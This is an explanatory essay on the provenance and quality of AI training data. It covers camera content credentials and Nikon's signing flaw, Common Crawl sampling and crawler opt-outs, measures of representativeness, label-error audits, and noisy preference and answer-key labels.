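The weakness was in the multiple-exposure function, which combines several shots into one picture. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without credentials onto the memory card of a Z6III that had them. He then had the Z6III combine that file with a neutral image, such as a black one, which adds nothing visible. The camera signed the result as its own photo, so Horshack did not have to break any cryptography.

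According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, he then used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a raw file from a second Z6III. After another multiple exposure, he had an exact digital copy of the image with a valid Nikon signature.

Nikon suspended the service and told users later in September that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that, according to Nikon, credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Photographers who had used the function honestly lost their credentials too, because revoking a certificate removes support for the true statements made with it as well as the false ones.

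Revocation also works only if somebody checks for it. At the time, validation tools did not check by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's pictures. When he forced the check, the pictures failed validation. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted the signature on an AI-generated image from a Z6III, while another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither tool reported the revocation. The specification allows a validator to skip the online check and record only that it did so. The manifest can then still count as valid, because no check has found the certificate revoked.

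Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), published on 25 August. In October Nikon released firmware version 2.01 for the camera. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include new lens settings and a fix for overexposed photographs, but nothing about credentials.

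In the Nikon case the credential was false, because the camera signed a statement that it had captured a picture it had only processed. Better firmware and compulsory revocation checks would largely solve that problem, but they would not help with a true credential on a misleading picture. If somebody photographs a screen showing an AI-generated image, the camera correctly records that it took a photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this with a 3D check that the subject was a real object and not a flat screen, but a staged road accident would pass that check. So would a genuine photograph of a truck, even if the photograph were too blurred to be useful to a classifier. The only way to find these problems is to look at the picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly notes that verification can't establish that a scene is true, or reveal events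 that nobody recorded.

### From the camera to the corpus

Suppose the truck photograph has a true credential and appears on a newspaper's website. The site may resize and compress it for different screens. A crawler then downloads one of these versions, and the developer's software crops or resizes it again to suit the model. C2PA designed the hard binding to match only one exact file, so any of these changes will make the check fail, even if the manifest is still attached.

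Deduplication can remove credentials too. An image with a manifest and a copy without one have different hashes, but a search for near-copies can match them and may keep either. Unless the developer sets the search to prefer the copy with the manifest, the provenance record may be lost. The specification also allows a manifest to be embedded in plain text as invisible characters, which a program that cleans up unusual characters would probably delete.

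A developer who wants to keep the provenance can validate each original file on arrival, then sign a new manifest for the resized version with the original as its parent. The specification also provides a "collection data hash", which attaches one manifest to many files, and gives the folders of an AI training set as an example. A validator can use this hash to detect that a listed file has changed or gone missing, but not that the collection never included a category such as motorcycles.

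So far, few images on the web have provenance data to preserve. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, checks images from websites for manifests. In its crawl of 1 July 2026, reported on its *C2PA content credentials* page, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one. Thirteen passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the bytes of another had changed since signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image. The sample is small and not randomly selected from the web, and four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site, so the true figure for news images could easily be lower. It could also have risen since July.

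This is partly because few devices create credentials. The first consumer camera to do so was a Leica in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In June 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that camera makers were still debating how to introduce them, and many preferred to wait. Phones may change this. Google's Pixel 10 brought credentials to millions of people, according to *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

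Platforms also remove Content Credentials. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 images and videos with ten AI tools in September 2026. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of their AI origin. The researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded what they could and checked again. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals. The exceptions were those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read, which include SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. TikTok consistently added a new credential recording its own AI label, and some YouTube downloads contained C2PA data. The test was small and used no camera photographs, but platforms that discard the metadata of AI-generated files probably discard the metadata of photographs too.

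A missing credential is very weak evidence about a picture's origin. It may mean that the device didn't support the standard, that a website compressed the file, or that somebody removed the manifest to hide something. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and warns against judging a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has them.

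### Marks for AI-generated media and for permission

A credential can be direct evidence of fitness when the corpus's purpose depends on how a picture was made. A detector of AI-generated images, for example, has to train on pictures of known origin. A camera's credential practically supplies the label "photograph", and an image generator's supplies "generated". Horshack's pug would be a label error in such a corpus. The credentialed photographs might also all come from a few recent camera models, and the detector could then learn to recognise those cameras and misjudge everything else.

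Developers of other models may want to leave out AI-generated pictures, or at least know how many they have. The standard's digital source type field records whether an AI system carried out an action. A surviving mark is fairly strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated, since few people gain by passing off a photograph as AI-generated. But removing the marked pictures may hardly change a corpus. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 crawled pictures are AI-generated and 5% of those, or 100, still have their marks. Removing those 100 leaves 1,900 generated pictures among 9,900, so their share falls from 20% to 19.2%.

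Finding even those 100 takes some care. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that OpenAI and Google put the source type inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the standard. In tests from March 2026 by the online publication Indicator, Pinterest recognised OpenAI's marks but not Google's. A developer's filter could easily miss one company's marks in the same way.

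More generators should be adding marks now. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated output since 2 August 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. The duty applies to the companies that provide the generators, so it increases the number of files that are marked when generated but doesn't stop websites from stripping the marks afterwards.

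Credentials can also record whether a creator permits AI training. C2PA once had its own assertions for this, with separate entries for data mining, AI training in general, training of generative AI, and use of the file as input to a finished model. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide *Writing assertions and actions* says that assertions from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) have replaced them. These assertions record the creator's wishes but don't block access to the file. If a platform strips out a refusal, developers downstream won't see it, so the absence of a refusal can't count as consent. A stated permission is valid only if the signer had the right to give it, and somebody who copied the picture could attach one too. Permission also has no bearing on quality, since a photographer can license 1,000 mislabelled pictures of trucks.

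### Keeping only credentialed items

Because a missing credential reveals so little, a cautious developer might keep only the pictures that have one. Each remaining picture would have a documented history, but the corpus could become much less representative.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 street photographs to train a model that will recognise vehicles in two countries. Country A supplies 6,000 and country B 4,000. Motorcycles appear in 5% of A's photographs and 50% of B's. Phones and cameras that can attach Content Credentials are common in A, where 10% of photographs reach the developer with a credential intact, but rare in B, where 1% do.

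| | All photographs | Credentialed photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6,000 | 600 |
| Country B | 4,000 | 40 |
| Country B's share | 40% | 6.25% |
| Photographs with motorcycles | 2,300 (23%) | 50 (7.8%) |

The filter has removed most of country B and about two-thirds of the motorcycles' share, although every credential is true and nobody has tampered with anything. In general:

B's share after filtering = B's share before × (B's credential rate ÷ the overall credential rate)

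Here that is 40% × (1% ÷ 6.4%), or 6.25%. The filter preserves the countries' shares only if both have the same rate. Each country's rate is the fraction of photographs that start with a credential multiplied by the fraction of those that keep it until collection. Country A's 10% could come from 20% of photographs starting with one and half of those keeping it, and B's 1% from 5% starting with one and a fifth keeping it. Even if everybody in both countries bought the same phone, B's share would fall if its people, unlike A's, mostly shared pictures through platforms that strip metadata.

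The conditions of access suggest that such differences are likely. Nikon offered its service only in selected countries, to customers who registered and applied for it. The function also limited continuous shooting when switched on, so photographers of sport and wildlife had a reason to leave it off. The credentialed images in the IPTC crawl were skewed in another way. Six of the 15 had OpenAI's signature and none had a camera maker's. If someone had kept only these images to get trustworthy photographs, at least 40% of the set would have come from an AI company's tools.

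The developer in the example could try to correct the balance by counting each credentialed photograph from A ten times and each one from B a hundred times. That restores the 60:40 split, but the model would then train repeatedly on the same 40 photographs from B, about 20 of them with motorcycles. Those 40 also come from people who own a recent phone or camera, and the streets they photograph may not be typical of the country. To choose the weights, the developer has to know how many photographs each country should supply, and the credentials don't provide that information.

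## Who and what web crawls leave out

### Measuring representativeness

In that example, the developer did not know how many photographs each country should supply. Those figures describe a target population, which is the people, places or uses that the finished model will serve. Judging whether a corpus is representative means comparing it with that target. Even an auditor who reads every file in the corpus therefore needs outside information about the target, for instance from a census or a survey of users.

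The simplest measure takes each group's share of the corpus and subtracts its share of the target. To get a single number, add up the differences, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in corpus − share in target|

The result is the fraction of the corpus that the developer would have to replace with material from other groups to match the target exactly.

For example, two suppliers each sell 100,000 recordings of telephone calls for training a speech recogniser. The signatures on both datasets verify, and every recording's language field is correct. One buyer runs a helpline in the north of a country, and another runs one in the south.

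| | Language A | Language B | Language C | Distance from northern callers | Distance from southern callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 90% | 8% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Second corpus | 55% | 27% | 18% | 5% | 35% |
| Northern callers | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Southern callers | 90% | 10% | 0% | | |

The northern buyer should prefer the second corpus and the southern buyer the first, although the files and signatures are the same for both.

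The distance depends on which groups the auditor chooses and whether the auditor counts recordings, hours or speakers. A corpus could match the callers' languages perfectly and contain nobody over 60. Leaving out a small group may also barely change the distance. A corpus that lacks a language spoken by 2% of callers may have a distance of only 2%. For small groups, the ratio of a group's share of the corpus to its share of callers is more informative. In the first corpus, language C's share is a tenth of its share among northern callers.

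Somebody also has to decide who belongs in the target population, and communities do not always want a larger share of the data. Longpre and colleagues point out, for example, that a community may not want to be represented in the data for facial-recognition surveillance.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Developers who train on Common Crawl often take "the web" as their target. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page offers "a copy of the Internet" in one answer and describes the data as "a sample of the web" in another. The second description is more accurate. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack (2024), in an interview for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, that it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contained the entire web.

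The crawler gets addresses from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish for crawlers, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in reply to a student's questions (Stegrell 2023, *Mixture of questions*). In August 2023 its database held 25 billion addresses. A random factor, combined with ranking signals, helps determine which new addresses enter the database, and addresses not seen for 13 months drop out (Nagel 2022, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*).

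Software then ranks each domain (such as example.org) by its "harmonic centrality". Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page gives the formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), added up over every other domain u

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. If 10 domains link directly to a site and another 100 reach it in two steps, they add 10 + 50 = 60 to its score. For a village website with one domain linking directly and ten reaching it in two steps, the sum is 1 + 5 = 6. Common Crawl uses this measure partly because spammers find it harder to inflate than PageRank, Google's ranking method.

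A domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler may fetch. The software raises the priority of new pages and pages it has not visited for a while, then takes addresses in order of priority until it reaches a monthly quota of about three billion. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk.

This procedure favours well-connected sites. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, and Baack argues that automated discovery makes material from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The crawler also runs on servers in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to show American visitors their English version. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) reports that English was the main language of 45% of pages in the releases it studied, and cautions that language frequencies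 in the crawl do not reflect how widely people use each language.

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Common Crawl's procedure is partly random but does not meet this condition, because a page that no known page links to and no sitemap lists has no chance of selection. Nobody has a list of the population, either. In Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the computer scientist Henry Thompson replied to a user that the question had no answer, because servers create many pages on the fly for each visitor.

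Researchers can still draw a random sample from within the crawl, because its index lists every page it holds. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this to track machine-written text. Its results describe the crawl, and extending them to the web requires a further assumption. The same is true of Common Crawl's published language statistics. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that these document the crawl without modelling what it samples.

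Slovakia's registry publishes every registered .sk domain, which provides something close to a population list for one small part of the web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 of these domains at random. In October 2026, 7,787 had a working site, and only 2,010 of those sites (26%) appeared in Common Crawl's releases for July to September. A developer who starts from those releases has no content from the other 74% to inspect, though these may include many sites that few people would miss.

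The gaps could grow if crawlers become more selective. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) studies directing crawlers towards sites whose pages a quality classifier scores highly. It warns that this may reduce the representation of languages and regions the classifier scores poorly, and that the crawler would then never collect some useful pages.

### Audits of languages and countries

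A corpus can list a language and contain almost none of it. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues examined 205 single-language and translation corpora from five public collections, three of them built from Common Crawl. Fifty-one volunteers read up to 100 lines from each corpus and marked whether the text was in the stated language and, for translation corpora, whether the translation was correct. They found no correct lines in 15 corpora, and in 87 fewer than half of the lines they read were correct.

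Overall averages hid the poor quality of the data in smaller languages. In mC4, a collection that Google built from Common Crawl, 93% of sentences were correct when every sentence counted equally, because English and a few other large languages dominate the total. The figure fell to 72% when every language counted equally. Much of the text labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana. Another collection had 48 labels for sign languages, attached to ordinary text that was mostly English or Spanish. A count of languages by label would have included all of these. Kreutzer and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for the risk that people see a long list of languages and believe that smaller ones now have usable data.

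The audit deliberately focused on the smallest corpora, so its failure rates do not apply to the collections as a whole, and developers have since built newer ones. Only one person read each line, sometimes without knowing the language. In a check on one collection, readers who did not know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. But an audit like this is quick, since reading 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours.

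The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced 3,916 public datasets dating from between 1990 and 2024 back to the organisations that released them, and recorded where each organisation had its headquarters (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*). The text datasets are mostly instructions and examples for training a model further after its main training on web data.

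| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Share from North American and European organisations | 93% of tokens | 61% of hours | 60% of hours |
| Share from African and South American organisations | under 0.2% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Gini coefficient for countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality: it is 0 if every country has an equal amount and approaches 1 if one country has nearly everything. The datasets' coverage has risen steadily to 67 countries and 608 languages, but the coefficients for countries have not changed significantly since 2013. Of the language measures, only the spread of language families in text improved.

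The audit would count a Swahili dataset released by an American university as American. The Gini coefficient also compares the data with an equal split between countries, which is rarely the right target. If one country has 90 million people and another has 10 million, data in proportion to population have a coefficient of 0.4, while a coefficient of 0 would mean nine times as much data per person in the smaller country. Longpre and colleagues leave open what a fair score would be. The shares are easier to interpret. Africa and South America have about a quarter of the world's people, so a share under 0.2% is a very large shortfall if the target is the world's population.

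### Websites that bar AI crawlers

Other pages are missing because website owners have asked crawlers to stay away. Owners do this mainly with robots.txt, a text file that specifies which pages each named crawler may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl obeys it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced how these files changed on about 14,000 domains behind three widely used web corpora, using monthly archive copies from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain as restricted if it completely shut out at least one of several AI developers or web archives. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the three corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share had reached 20–33% by April 2024, and for news sites in that group it had risen from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. A developer that obeys only the rules for its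 own crawler would lose fewer tokens. Among the largest sources of one corpus, C4, the rules excluded OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens and Common Crawl from 13.3%. The audit suggested that crawls respecting these restrictions would shift from news, forums and social media towards the websites of organisations and shops.

Refusal rates also vary among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed by 55.4% of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, but by only 3.7% of those rated low. At these rates, a hypothetical collection of 600 high-rated and 400 low-rated outlets would shrink to about 268 and 385. The high-rated outlets' share would fall from 60% to 41%, even if nobody intended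 to favour poor journalism.

Real corpora seem to have moved in the same direction. In FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from high-rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the first release from 2020 to 0.26% in one from 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the drop, and the result depends on one website's ratings. They also compared a sample of Common Crawl with the million most visited websites and found similar languages and topics, apart from less adult content and more German, so an auditor who checked only language and topic would have missed the change within the news.

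Removing sites that refuse AI crawlers affects some corpora more than others. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) removed from an English educational corpus every site that barred at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. The shares of news and science fell and that of personal blogs rose, but the overall distribution of topics hardly changed. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, applied the same kind of filter to an English corpus and a multilingual one, and lost more tokens from the English data. Respecting refusals may therefore slightly raise the share of other languages.

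Many site owners did not choose to opt out of AI training themselves. Lawenda checked 3.4 million working sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that 78% of the Czech opt-outs came from software companies' default settings. Nearly all of these were from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which appears to have added the setting in August or September. The setting allows search engines to use a page but refuses AI training. Common Crawl can still collect the shops, but a developer who respects the refusal has to remove them, so one company's product decision can change what a Czech corpus contains within weeks.

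### Counting with origin records

If provenance records give each document's source, country, language and date, an auditor can count how much of the corpus comes from each group and compare releases over time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti needed the source addresses in FineWeb to measure the change in news, and Fan and colleagues needed them to apply refusals made after the pages were collected.

The counts are only as accurate as the fields they are based on. Kreutzer and colleagues' results show that a language field can be badly wrong. Country is also hard to determine, because anyone in the world can use a .com address. The recorded source may be a site that copied the text from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out, but 0.267% of the remaining documents still shared a long passage with the *New York Times*, compared with 0.354% before, often because other sites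 had republished its articles. The date on a crawled page is normally the date of collection, which may be years after the text was written.

Missing fields make a group's share of the corpus uncertain. If 70% of documents have a country field, and 10% of those come from country B, then B's share of the whole corpus could be anything from 7% to 37%.

Complete and accurate fields still describe only what the crawler collected. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 2.94% of working sites on the Common Crawl list opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of working sites missing from it. The difference came from sites that bar Common Crawl's own crawler, which are rarely on the list because the crawler obeys them. An auditor who used the list to count opt-outs would miss about a third of the Slovak ones, and could discover this only by comparing the list with the registry. Outsiders face a similar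 problem with a developer's own account of its data. Shen and colleagues explain that it is very difficult to check whether the account is complete without already knowing which missing items to test for.

### Reweighting an unrepresentative corpus

One objection to this counting is that a corpus doesn't have to be representative for the model to treat people fairly, because developers can reweight the data in training, as with the street photographs. The northern helpline could buy the first corpus and weight each recording by its language's target share divided by that language's share of the corpus. Recordings in language A would count 0.56 times, those in B 3.75 times and those in C ten times, which would reduce the distance from the target to zero. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest a similar adjustment to the sampling of web data to make up for crawler restrictions.

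There is also evidence that a changed mix can be harmless. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on their corpus with and without the sites that had opted out. Average scores on ten general tests were 42.5% with those sites, 42.8% without them, and 42.6% after removing a further 1,158 news publishers. The researchers think that smaller publishers and republished articles filled the gaps. But the models trained without the sites were worse at spotting subtly falsified facts, and removing medical publishers noticeably reduced medical knowledge. The models were small and the tests measured general knowledge in English, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model serves particular groups of people.

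Matching the target also doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. A language spoken by 0.1% of callers would receive 100 of 100,000 recordings, probably too few to learn from. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with a translation model's performance in 21 languages. Performance correlated more strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73) than with the proportion that were good (0.44). A developer may need to deliberately exceed the target share for a small language.

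Equal shares are not the goal in themselves, as the objection says. But as with the street photographs, weighting requires the target shares and adds no new material. Averages from the weighted helpline corpus would be only about as precise as those from 29,000 evenly weighted recordings, by a standard formula from survey statistics that wasn't designed for neural networks. Weighting also requires a correct group label for each item. Multiplying mC4's "Hawaiian" text by ten would mostly add Twi, because most of that text is mislabeled.

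The 15 corpora in which Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers found no correct line may contain no usable text to weight, so somebody may have to find new text. Since December 2024, Common Crawl's Web Languages Project has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses for the crawler to visit. In early 2026, Common Crawl and several partners also released CommonLID, a test for language-identification software. It contains more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers from those language communities.

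## Wrong labels in unaltered datasets

A corpus that matches its users perfectly can still teach a model wrong answers. A label error is a wrong answer or category attached to a training or test example. An integrity check does not detect label errors that were already there when someone signed the data.

### How labels go wrong

Some labels are wrong because annotators made a slip or lacked the relevant knowledge. Jin and Zhu (2026) examined datasets that pair an English question with the database query that should answer it, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. One query was meant to find the weather near a point, but its annotators had swapped the latitude and longitude. Another was meant to count pupils in grades 1 to 12 but used a column that also includes kindergarten.

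Other items have more than one right answer. ImageNet labels each of its photographs with one of 1,000 categories. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 pictures that researchers use for testing and found that a third show objects from several categories. The search query that retrieved a picture typically determines which object the original label names. Exam questions can have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about metal fatigue whose answer key assumes 10 million load cycles. One million is an equally standard choice but gives a different answer.

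Some labels are wrong because none of the available options fits. Volkov's team found that 3.8% of the ImageNet pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Similarly, annotators comparing two poor chatbot answers have to pick one at random if the form has no "both are bad" option, as *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) points out.

Software that writes labels can repeat one mistake thousands of times, and even a low error rate can matter. For example, a program might read the medical reports of 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a disease. If it labels all 10 correctly but also marks 2% of the healthy patients, about 20 people, as ill, a perfect diagnostic system would find only 10 of the 30 labelled cases, and its measured sensitivity would be 33%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found this effect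 in simulations of radiology labels. The diagnostic system's measured sensitivity was often too low when the labelling model correctly cleared fewer than 99% of healthy patients.

Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked six people whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The annotators agreed fairly often on whether a comment was about immigration, but less often on whether it was hostile. Some comments on the border between criticising a policy and attacking a group may have no single correct label. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to explain each label. A workable rule is to call a label an error only if no reasonable reading of the item and the instructions supports it. If the corpus is supposed to represent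 a range of opinion, it should include the remaining disagreement.

### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a model to choose which ones to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. Ten traffic clips, six labelled "car" and four labelled "truck", can illustrate it.

The auditor first needs label probabilities for each clip from a model that has not trained on that clip, because a model can memorise a wrong label. The auditor usually gets these "out-of-sample" probabilities by splitting the dataset into parts, training a model on all but one, predicting the labels of the part left out, and repeating until every clip has a prediction.

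| Given label | Model's probability of "car" | Model's probability of "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Car (six clips) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Truck (four clips) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 |

Next, the auditor computes a threshold for each class:

t(j) = average of p(j) over all examples labelled j

The threshold for "car" is 4.2 ÷ 6 = 0.70, and the threshold for "truck" is 2.6 ÷ 4 = 0.65. Separate thresholds help when a model is generally more confident about one class than another.

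The auditor then builds a count matrix:

C(i, j) = number of examples labelled i for which p(j) ≥ t(j)

An example that passes several thresholds counts only towards the class with the highest probability, and one that passes none isn't counted.

| | Likely car | Likely truck | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "car" | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled "truck" | 1 | 3 | 0 |

To estimate the error rate, the auditor scales each row up to the full number of labels in that class:

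estimated share labelled i but really j = (C(i, j) ÷ row total) × (number labelled i ÷ number of examples)

This gives (1 ÷ 5) × (6 ÷ 10) = 12% for trucks labelled "car" and (1 ÷ 4) × (4 ÷ 10) = 10% for cars labelled "truck", so about 22% of the labels, or two clips, are probably wrong. The auditor flags the two clips where the given label's probability is furthest below the other class's. The differences for these clips are 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

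Finally, people listen to the flagged clips. One might be a truck that an annotator labelled "car", and the other a truck with a quiet engine that the model mistook for a car.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so every truck is equally likely to get the label "car". Annotators often break this assumption by making the same mistake on the same sort of item. If they always call vans trucks, the model will learn to do the same, and its predictions will match the wrong labels. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) warns that such errors can go undetected. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the flags differed from the errors people recognised in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Auditing only the flagged items therefore gives a poor estimate of how many errors remain.

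### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten datasets that researchers had used for years. For each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets, five workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

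| Dataset | Contents | Items | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 categories | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 categories | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
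| QuickDraw | Sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online discussion posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3%, and on average about half of the flagged labels in a dataset were wrong. The datasets were unchanging, widely copied files, and a copy of the ImageNet labels would have passed a hash check with all 2,916 errors in it.

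The rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. Experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures judged 16% of the labels wrong, which suggested a total nearer 20%. That figure includes pictures for which both the given label and another one were right. Volkov and colleagues put the share of incorrect labels at about 12% and count pictures with several correct labels separately. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that for only 86% of pictures did the two agree on whether the original label was right. An error rate therefore depends partly on the auditors' rules.

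Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved NASNet from first to 29th and ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of correctable errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

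Some newer datasets have far higher error rates. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one set of database questions and 62.8% in another. They corrected 100 examples related to the first set and retested 16 systems. One system rose from seventh place to first, and others moved by as many as nine places.

### Preference judgements

Errors like these also affect the data that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after its main training. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

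*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are wrong, compared with 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Such estimates should be treated with caution because a preference often has no correct answer to compare it with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators give ratings without holding an opinion, and others make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the analysis reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

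Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's average score on a standard test only from 0.843 to 0.804. Trying to correct errors can do more damage than leaving them alone. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One method treated a preference as wrong if most of a group of six reward models disagreed with it.

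| Average score of the trained model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Removing the suspect preferences | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Reversing the suspect preferences | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Removing suspect labels helped with both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but reversing them helped only with HH-RLHF. *RLTHF* (2025) also reports better results after reversing suspect labels in HH-RLHF. If the estimated error rates are roughly right, most of the suspect labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were probably correct, so reversing them added errors.

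### Answer keys for reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers often train language models without a reward model. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards those that match an answer key or pass a set of tests. If the key is wrong, the program can reward wrong answers and fail to reward right ones.

The evidence on how much wrong labels matter looks contradictory at first. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results. The loss was about two points at 30% and much larger at 40%. The evaluation had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

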